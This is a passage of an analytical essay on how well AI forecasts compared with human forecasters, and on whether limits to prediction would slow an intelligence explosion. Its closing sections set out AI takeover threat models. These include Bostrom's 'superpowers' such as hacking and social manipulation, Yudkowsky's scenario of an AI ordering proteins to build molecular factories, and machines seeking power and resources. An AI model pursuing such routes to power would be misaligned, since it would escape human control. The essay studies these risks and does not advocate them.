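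"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weak claim, because the test could have missed a real difference. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time.

The superforecasters also made their forecasts in 2024. To compare them with systems that answered different questions two years later, the institute had to use a statistical extrapolation, which it says becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that every claim of parity compares improving AI with a snapshot of human performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute concedes the point and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

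### How a test can flatter a machine

Questions on Metaculus and ForecastBench are about events that have not happened yet. Researchers who don't want to wait can test an AI on past events instead, but the answers can leak to it, as they did in tests of AI traders on past prices.

In 2024, the Center for AI Safety released a bot called FiveThirtyNine and claimed it outperformed experienced human forecasters. The centre had tested it on past events, with a filter that was supposed to keep later news out of its searches. Critics soon found an article about Israel and Iran that was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. Even an unaltered article can reveal the answer. If Israel has attacked Iran, a search engine is likely to rank old articles that predicted an attack above those that ruled one out. When the AI researcher Danny Halawi ran the bot on 324 other questions, its Brier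 score was 0.195, much worse than the human crowd's 0.141 (lower is better).

A bot can also score well by copying people. On market questions, ForecastBench gives the systems the current market price. A bot that answers 70% when the price implies a 70% chance gets the market's score without doing any forecasting. Dominus (2026) therefore compared the forecasters on ForecastBench with the prices they had received. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it by more than chance could explain across so many comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest to doing so. This is a good reason to doubt that either is much better than the market, but it doesn't show that people forecast better than AI.

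*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) makes a stronger claim for human forecasters. A forecast adds information if combining it with the market price predicts better than the price alone. In 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the leading language models added almost nothing, and newer models added no more than older ones. The superforecasters added at least ten times as much. But this is a company's preprint, and its human figure comes from the only round with individual human forecasts available, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

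A bot that only copied market prices could not make money from them, but some developers have made money. Hindustan Times reports that the startup FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on $100,000 that it bet on the prediction market Kalshi. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Luck could explain the second result, because a gambler with no skill who makes fair bets has up to a 1 in 55,000 chance of turning $35 into that much, and several would succeed if a few hundred thousand people tried. The FutureSearch result is more useful because the company had announced a strategy and a starting sum, but three months is too short to establish an advantage.

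All these tests cover short periods. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions ForecastBench has resolved are skewed towards its shortest horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks people are still better than AI at forecasting years ahead. Nobody can check this properly, because capable AI forecasters have not existed for long enough.

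The tests also leave out the forecasts that matter most to an agent choosing what to do. A government considering a new tax wants to know how the tax would change the chance of a recession. In about 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Voters may throw out a government because the economy is failing, so a recession can be more likely after a change of government even if the change doesn't cause it.

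History happens only once, so researchers cannot see what would have followed from a different choice. The institute is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there to measure the effect.

Both human and AI forecasters have predicted AI progress poorly. Early in the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among a series of forecasts that underestimated AI. Some experts think these errors amount to a single mistake, since progress in one area of AI usually comes with progress in others. The usual method of starting from past rates of change may also work badly in a field changing so fast.

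### Whether Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has failed

The prediction has held so far, but it has barely been tested. Until 2025 the bots were clearly worse than the professionals, so their results could not show whether bots can pull ahead. Now that bots and professionals are roughly level, the next few tournaments will be much more informative.

The results since then fit two different explanations. The bots may have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, in which case they will stay level with the professionals. Or they may be passing the human level and will keep improving, as chess programs did in the 1990s. The improvement of about 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 suggests that they will keep improving. The improvement of only one point between spring and summer might suggest a limit, but it is far too small and uncertain to show that progress has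 stopped.

The Cup has not refuted the prediction either, because the prediction concerns trained people, especially teams of them. The Metaculus professionals fit that description much better, and no bot team has beaten them. However, human forecasters already use AI for research, so the professionals' results may be partly due to AI.

To refute the prediction, the bots would have to beat a team like this clearly and repeatedly. The spring test could not have detected a lead much smaller than 3.6 points, which is roughly the difference between giving a 62% chance and a 60% chance to something that happens. Even if the bots clearly won by two points, the two sides might disagree about whether the difference was meaningful.

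### Estimates of the ceiling

The most pessimistic evidence about how much room there is above the best humans comes from sport and film. In 2010, Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and two colleagues compared prediction markets with very simple statistical models. For American football, the model used only which team was playing at home and how many games each side had recently won and lost. The market's typical error was 3% smaller than the model's. For films' box office revenue, the model used the number of screens and how often people had searched for the film online, and the market's error was 6% smaller.

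Reeves takes this as a sign that simple models may already be close to the best possible forecast. If thousands of people with money at stake can improve so little on a forecast based on two or three facts, most of the remaining error may be irreducible.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replies that sports leagues work hard to keep results uncertain, because few people would watch if the winner were obvious. Leagues make teams more equal through salary caps and through drafts, which give weak teams first choice of new players. Even adding the teams' records to a model based only on home advantage produced a small gain, about twice the market's further gain. So a small gain here can represent useful knowledge. Similarly, the film model could already distinguish a blockbuster on thousands of screens from an independent film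 on three.

The researchers anticipated part of this objection. They looked separately at games between winning and losing teams, which made up 37% of the total. The market's typical error in these games was 13.0 points and the simple model's was 13.5, so the market's advantage was still small. Alexander isn't convinced, because forecasters do much better on world events. The market's Brier score in sport is about 0.04 better than the score for always answering 50%, while the professionals on Metaculus are 0.13 better than that baseline.

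This comparison slightly overstates the professionals' skill. About two-thirds of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve to no, so someone who knew only that could answer 33% every time and score 0.22, which is 0.03 better than 0.25. The remaining 0.10 is still more than twice the figure for sport. World events seem more predictable than football games, but we can't tell from this how much predictability people have yet to find.

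Alexander estimates the ceiling on a scale where an average person scores 0, the best AI forecasters about 30, professional forecasters 35 and perfect foresight 100. He puts Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, at 40 to 50. He then estimates the ceiling in three ways, each time assuming that the best possible AI would improve on people by as much as one forecaster or player has improved on another. For each ceiling, he estimates the probability that the AI would give, on average, to an event that later happens when a market gives it a 50% chance.

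| Size of the AI's advantage | Ceiling | AI's average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety over ordinary professionals | 65 | 56% |
| The best chess programs over human champions | 85 | 62% |

An improvement from 50% to 54% represents more skill than it might seem to. The average covers only events that happened, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have leaned the wrong way on some of them. Suppose the AI's forecasts are always equally far from 50%, whether above or below. To average 54% on the events that happen, it must answer about 64% or 36% each time, and lean the right way 64% of the time. Its Brier score on these questions would be 0.23, against the market's 0.25. An average of 62% would require answers of about 74% or 26%, and give a Brier score of 0.19. So if the highest estimate is right, questions that the market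 puts at 50% would often have a clear favourite.

Alexander admits that the estimates are rough. He calculated some of the reference scores quickly, relying increasingly on AI. The scale is logarithmic, so equal steps on it are not equal gains in accuracy. The figure of 50 for Samotsvety comes from the team's own record of its successes, which he calls something of an advertisement. One reviewer suggested 40 for messier conditions. He also treats all political forecasting as a single category, although some questions may be almost entirely predictable to a good enough mind and others hardly at all. He offers all this to explain why he gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people, and does not claim to have refuted Reeves.

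The second and third estimates depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. If the team scores 50, it is 15 points above the professionals, and adding another 15 gives 65. If it scores 40, it is only five points above them, and the same method gives 45. Alexander's chess estimate adds three such gaps, which would put the ceiling at 95 in the first case and 55 in the second. His figure of 85 lies between the two.

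Chess is also a doubtful guide because players can see the whole board, so all the distance between a champion and perfect play is room for improvement. In forecasting a war, some of the distance between a professional and perfect foresight is irreducible error, and the chess comparison cannot show how much. Alexander told readers of his draft that he uses chess only to see how close top humans come to the best possible play, but this does not answer the objection.

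The comparisons show roughly what moderate progress would look like, but they cannot settle the dispute with Reeves, because each is based on an assumed gain that only better forecasts could demonstrate. If AI keeps improving at other tasks but its forecasting scores level off near the professionals', Reeves's view will look much stronger.

### Surprise and missing information

In *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues that AI will not end surprises, because it often lacks the information that matters. Governments such as North Korea's are very hard to spy on, and rivals deliberately spread false information, which AI makes easier to produce.

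Brenner's best example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A political dispute kept American spy planes from flying over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, since it had never done such a thing before. He thinks a system trained on historical data would tend to make the same mistake.

A superintelligence could not have deduced what the photographs showed either. But it might have put the chance of missiles at 20% when the analysts ruled them out, and pointed out that one flight would settle the question. The missing data limited how certain anyone could be, but the analysts could still have avoided being confident in the wrong answer.

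Some of Brenner's other cases suggest that people have been well below the limit. In 1973, the head of Israeli military intelligence was sure that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. In 1941, senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. Brenner argues that AI cannot open closed minds, and a leader can indeed ignore a good forecast. But a forecaster that weighed the 1973 evidence without the intelligence chief's certainty could have done better.

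Brenner also argues that politics will remain harder to predict than the weather, because governments react to each other's moves, whereas preparing for rain doesn't affect whether it rains. Whether politics is harder to predict depends on the question. Anyone can be more confident that the United States won't bomb Canada next month than a meteorologist can be that it will rain there next week. His argument is stronger for decisions that a government is trying to conceal, since that government can change its plans if it learns of a forecast.

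Tournament scores are a poor measure of the ability Brenner cares about. Suppose two forecasters each consider 100 possible surprise attacks, and one of them happens. The first gives every attack a 1% chance and gets a Brier score of 0.0099. The second gives the real attack 30% and the others 1%, and scores 0.0050. Only the second forecaster gave anyone a reason to prepare, but both scores look excellent, and the difference between them would disappear among hundreds of ordinary questions.

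A successful warning can even count as a mistake. If the defenders put their forces on alert because of the second forecaster's 30% forecast, the enemy may call off the attack, and the scorer will record a false alarm.

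## Whether limits on prediction bear on the intelligence explosion

A machine that forecasts wars no better than a good team of people might still be a far better engineer than anyone on that team. Limits on prediction would weaken the case for an intelligence explosion if any step in the argument relied on long-range foresight, so we have to check each step.

### The steps of the argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at all intellectual activities. He inferred that such a machine would also be better than people at designing machines, which would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

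Limits on prediction directly affect only Good's definition. Taken literally, it requires a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Predicting a pinball's path is an intellectual activity, and no machine can far surpass people at it beyond a dozen or so bounces, so the machine he defines cannot exist. But his argument uses only the part about designing machines. If we define the machine as one that far surpasses people at designing machines, the argument works as before, whether or not the machine can predict the weather.

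In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers divided the argument for an intelligence explosion into three premises, which are that people will build AI as intelligent as themselves, that they or it will then build AI more intelligent than any human, and that this will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers allowed that a disaster or a decision to stop could interrupt the process. The last premise depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine could design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth successor would be about 117 times as intelligent as the first machine (1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117).

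The thesis compares a designer's ability with the ability of what it designs, so predicting share prices or voters matters only if designing AI requires it. Thorstad criticises the thesis on other grounds. Chalmers's main evidence is that a small difference between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed. Turing designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

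The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the argument as a question about returns on investment. An AI does some thinking, uses the results to improve its software or buy more computers, and can then do more thinking. He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. At *k* = 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. With *k* below 1, it would have levelled off. The doubling was that slow only because a few neutrons appeared after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example shows how much can depend on a small difference in returns and on how long each round takes, though Yudkowsky does not claim that AI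 behaves like uranium.

One possibility he considers closely resembles the argument from chaos. Suppose that an AI puts *w* units of work into improving itself and gets back only the logarithm of *w*. An investment of 1,000 units returns ln(1,000), or about 6.908. If the AI reinvests that as well, it gets ln(1,006.908), or about 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. An intelligence explosion would then end at once. But the logarithm in the formula for a forecast horizon comes from the way errors grow in a chaotic system, which is no reason to expect logarithmic returns to AI research.

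### Intelligence defined as foresight

Guinn's *Limits of the Technological Singularity* links limits on prediction to the intelligence explosion by defining intelligence as foresight, so a machine whose forecast horizon hardly grows is hardly more intelligent. By this definition, a machine could design chips and prove theorems a thousand times faster than any person and still count as barely superhuman. Its successors could keep improving at both tasks, even if the definition ruled out calling the process an intelligence explosion.

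Yudkowsky criticised an earlier argument of this kind by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney. Mahoney had defined self-improvement as an increase in an isolated system's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that could produce the system. This complexity provably grows no faster than the logarithm of time. Yudkowsky accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out a real intelligence explosion only if a machine needs this kind of complexity to do important things in the world, which he thought plainly false.

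He also gave an example of a limit on prediction that applies to every mind but has not stopped people from building faster computers. The Busy Beaver problem is, roughly, to find the longest time a program of a given size can run before it stops, excluding programs that never stop. No system can work out the answer for programs larger than its own Kolmogorov complexity, and Yudkowsky doubted that even a civilisation spanning a galaxy would get very far.

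Yudkowsky usually defines intelligence as the ability to steer the future towards preferred outcomes, efficiently and in many fields. Like Guinn, he uses a definition that suits his conclusion, and he admits that any definition he offers is part of his theory. Guinn could fairly object that steering also requires foresight. But an agent that can observe the results of its actions and correct its mistakes may need only a little, so a short forecast horizon doesn't imply low ability.

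### Two rates of growth

A simple model shows how both sides could be right. Suppose that every year a series of AI systems becomes ten times more precise in its measurements and twice as fast at designing software. In Guinn's chaotic equation, the gain in precision adds about 4.2 steps to the forecast horizon each year. The table starts from the 49 steps that Guinn found for an error of one ångström.

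| Year | Precision | Forecast horizon | Design speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 49 steps | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 53 steps | 2 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 70 steps | 32 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 91 steps | 1,024 |

After ten years the machines can predict less than twice as far ahead as they could at the start, but they design software a thousand times faster. Someone who measured progress only by how far ahead they can predict would therefore think it modest and miss the acceleration in software design.

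Faster growth would barely lengthen the prediction horizon. In one of Bostrom's models, described by Thorstad, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. If precision also grew a thousandfold in those 17.9 months, the horizon would lengthen by only about 13 steps. The gain would be even smaller for weather, because the smallest errors there grow fastest.

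The model shows that a slowly growing prediction horizon is compatible with an intelligence explosion. It does not show that an explosion will happen, because the doubling of design speed is an assumption of the model. That assumption would fail if machines needed much longer forecasts to keep designing better machines.

### Guessing which ideas will work

AI research does require one kind of prediction, because researchers have to guess which ideas for improving a model are worth testing. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They have made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. Two of the most active contributors told METR that most of the time had gone into ideas that did not work.

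AI companies use a lot of computing power to find out what works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

Suppose each test takes a week and one idea in ten works. A machine that tests ideas at random succeeds about every ten weeks. If it could always tell in advance which ideas would work, it would succeed every week, so perfect judgement would make it ten times faster. But suppose results are so hard to foresee that even the best possible judge picks a working idea only one time in four. Then better judgement can make research at most 2.5 times faster, and to go faster still, the machine would have to invent better ideas or run more tests.

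This is the best reason to think that limits on prediction could restrain an intelligence explosion. A machine would still have to wait a week for each result, however fast it thought. Progress need not be slow, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so the number of experiments could grow quickly too. Research would advance about as fast as its supply of chips allowed, without the runaway acceleration that Good expected.

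Nobody has shown that the results of AI research are mostly irreducible, though, and there is some reason to doubt that they are. Unlike a stranger's future decision, an AI experiment is a computer program, and the researcher has all of its code and data. The researcher lacks only a good enough theory, or enough computing power, to work out the result, and greater intelligence should help with both. Researchers can already predict some results this way. According to Cunningham and colleagues, capabilities have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training computing power, across many orders of magnitude.

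In 2025, the AI researcher Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested how well people and AI models could predict which of two published research ideas had performed better in experiments. For ideas about language processing, a group of 25 experts was right 48.9% of the time, about chance, and the researchers' AI system was right 64.4% of the time. Across all 1,585 pairs, the system was right 77% of the time. The researchers had trained it on about 6,000 other pairs, and leading models without that training did no better than chance. A laboratory that could test only one idea from each pair would choose the better one about 1.5 times as often by following the system as by guessing.

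This suggests that human judgement about experiments is well below the limit. The test used ideas that someone had thought worth publishing, so it doesn't show how well the system would sort through the far larger number that researchers abandon. Choosing between two existing ideas is also easier than finding a promising direction that nobody has tried.

Small experiments can also mislead. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others which found that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 1.5-fold a year when used at small scale, but 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models. If the best ideas work mainly in large models, a machine cannot find them by running thousands of cheap tests on small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

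*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms have no effect until someone supplies more computing power.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Thorstad doubts the intelligence explosion mainly because research gets harder as it proceeds. He compares it to fishing in a pond where the slow, gullible fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip from 1971 to 2014, but their research became eighteen times less productive, so they had to spend vastly more on research. Thorstad argues that using AI systems as researchers would not remove the problem,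 because the remaining ideas are harder to find.

This bears on whether returns stay high enough for each generation of machines to improve the next, and doesn't involve forecasting people or the weather. Thorstad also warns against extending a curve just because it has been rising. A 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but growth has slowed and the United Nations expects the population to level off at around 11 billion.

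His next objection is that one slow component can hold back a whole process. If a machine speeds up nine-tenths of a job without limit and leaves the rest unchanged, the job gets at most ten times faster. Programmers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, which makes Claude, the company's engineers could no longer review it fast enough. Anthropic has since had Claude review code as well, so this bottleneck may ease, but others, such as building power stations, depend on slower physical work.

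Thorstad comes closest to the argument from chaos when he considers how much extra computing power improves performance. He cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponentially more computing power produced only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. The number of transistors in the best circuits increased by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

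However, whether a linear improvement is small depends on the scale. The Elo ratings used in chess are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means a player scores about ten times as many points as the opponent, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred times as many. A player's advantage therefore grows exponentially as their rating rises linearly. The survey also measured the effect of computing power, whereas an intelligence explosion would depend heavily on better algorithms. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than the hardware running them.

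In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give further reasons to expect limits on the speed of AI research. AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades. A study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If that is right, a flood of papers written by AI systems might make it harder for the best ones to get attention. But AI systems might not share the habits of human academics, who have careers to protect and limited time to read.

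Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on how slow testing is in the outside world. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but a similar cycle of testing and improvement took self-driving cars over two decades, because mistakes on the road can kill people. Testing drugs or economic policies on people is slow for the same reason. They accept that machines might speed up work on AI methods without limit, but think a gradual increase in automation is more likely. They use the idea that people are near the limit of prediction only to argue about what AI could do in society, not to argue against self-improvement.

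### Research with quick feedback

Much of AI research is more like AlphaZero's training than like testing cars. Researchers can often test a change the same day they make it, so they have less need to predict far ahead.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives an example. The company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic chose the task and reported its own results, but speed is easy to measure, which leaves little room for bias in judging them.

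The speedrun was a harder test because people had already found most of the easy improvements. METR gave six AI models the 78th record version, from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend. The Decoder reports that AI agents had so far made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the lower branches. The two results would make sense together if current systems find easy improvements very quickly but are much weaker at finding hard ones, as one would expect from Thorstad's argument.

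Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an entire research project, an open problem about whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, if the strong model did no better than the weak one, to 100%, if it did as well as it would when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

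Choosing the problem is part of what researchers call taste, which also includes knowing which results to trust and when to give up. Anthropic says people are still better at this, but it tested whether its models are improving. It took 129 real research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the person had made the better suggestion. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

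Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had made mistakes, so these figures do not show that Claude has better taste than they do. A model that merely did something different would often have looked better. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, although a Claude model judged the suggestions and might favour those like its own.

Anthropic argues that even if AI never acquires good taste, people could choose the research directions and leave nearly everything else to machines, because most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. New ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. Dividing the work this way would speed up research a great deal, but by Amdahl's law the human share would eventually limit the gain.

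### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily better code. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

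OpenAI's staff also use AI heavily. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart from the company in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to around $600 in late August. Spending measures how much AI the researchers used, and their useful results may have grown by a much smaller proportion.

Rapid progress does not by itself show that an intelligence explosion has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which progress can be fast without being self-amplifying, for instance because research was already very productive. Self-amplifying progress can also begin before anyone notices an acceleration, and it can end when research becomes harder. If companies share their improvements, progress across the whole field can become self-amplifying even when no single company's progress is.

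Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how strong the feedback is. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no increase in human researchers or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This is a lower bar than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. In their model, progress accelerates if

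(return to research) × (research gained per point of capability) × (points of capability gained from better algorithms) > 1.

They take the return to research to be about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the amount of research effort have both roughly tripled each year. To measure capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. They estimate that the score rises by about 6.5 points when the efficiency of the algorithms is multiplied by *e*, or about 2.7. The condition is then

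1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1,

so *x* must be more than about 0.15. In other words, each additional point on the index must make research about 15% more productive.

They then estimate what has actually happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes them four times as productive, the average gain per point is

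4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%.

That is below the threshold, even though it relies on a self-reported figure that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. To reach 15% per point, AI would have had to make research about ten times as productive over those 16 points.

There could have been a recent acceleration that the average does not show. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, the gain was about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect has probably been growing, and their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But research also needs computing power, so it does not become four times as productive just because engineers do. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

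The condition depends partly on how well a machine can predict the results of experiments, since better guesses would raise the amount of research gained from each point of capability. It does not depend on how well the machine can predict weather, elections or share prices. Human decisions can also slow AI research by reducing the supply of computing power, whether or not anyone predicts them. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

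Cunningham and colleagues also consider how an acceleration might end. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls from 1 to 0.505, and further improvements can never quite halve the original total. They call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a program run faster, and to help less with choosing a model's basic design.

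### Whether the resulting machines would outcompete people

If AI research accelerates, it might produce machines that are very good at AI research but much less impressive elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. They think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term. Machines might then solve famous problems in mathematics while progressing slowly in less tidy fields, although a discovery such as a much more efficient way to learn could quickly spread the gains.

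Claims about competition with people therefore depend on which abilities a machine would need. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six tasks at which a machine might be so good that it had a "superpower". The last column of the table is an assessment of how much each task depends on forecasting people far ahead.

| Superpower | What it involves | Need for long-range forecasts of people |
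|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving AI systems, including itself | Low |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | Low |
| Technology research | Designing new technologies, such as drugs or weapons | Low |
| Economic productivity | Doing work that earns money | Low for most work, high for some investments |
| Social manipulation | Persuading people and organisations | Moderate |
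| Strategising | Planning to reach distant goals against opposition | High |

Hacking requires the least foresight, because a computer responds to an attack in a fraction of a second and the attacker can often practise on a copy of the system. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks. But finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and the same ability helps defenders repair their systems.

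Technology research depends on physical experiments, but these rarely require predicting what people will do. In a scenario that Yudkowsky describes, an AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins over the internet from laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses them to build molecular factories. The plan depends on molecules behaving as the AI expects and on the laboratories filling its orders, so it requires little prediction of human behaviour. The AI would probably need many attempts, waiting for a new delivery after each failure, and a laboratory might ask questions.

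Social manipulation falls in between. AI can already change people's opinions more than expert persuaders can, and it doesn't need to predict each person's reactions to do so. But the effects of a single conversation mostly fade within months, and keeping a political movement loyal for ten years takes much more foresight than winning someone's vote tomorrow.

Limits on prediction matter most for strategy. Bostrom argues that a machine with a superpower for improving intelligence could use it to acquire the other superpowers. That seems plausible for hacking and technology research, where people are probably far from the limit of what is possible. It is much less plausible for long-range strategy, because a machine cannot acquire foresight that no mind can have. However much it improved, it might plan a ten-year struggle for power only somewhat better than a capable general or politician.

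But an agent can prepare for a future it cannot predict. Yudkowsky points out that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, materials and intelligence, so machines with very different goals would have reason to seek all three. A machine could know that money and computing power will be useful in ten years without knowing what the world will look like then. People save for retirement on the same principle. If the machine were much better than its rivals at research and business, it could build a large advantage without an elaborate plan.

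Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. They think people should concentrate on stopping capable systems from gaining too much power, for example by limiting each system's access to what its task requires. Such limits could work against a machine far better than people at hacking or research if it couldn't use those abilities without permission. The limits would be hard to maintain if companies and armies kept giving their systems more access to stay ahead of each other.

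The speed of an intelligence explosion would also affect whether people keep control of AI. People usually control new technologies by watching what goes wrong and changing the rules, which can take years. Suppose it takes three years to notice a danger and pass a law against it. If AI capabilities double every two years, they will be nearly three times as great when the law takes effect. If they double every four months, they will be about 500 times as great, and the law may cover systems that nobody uses any more. People could then lose control even to machines that can't predict any further ahead than people can.
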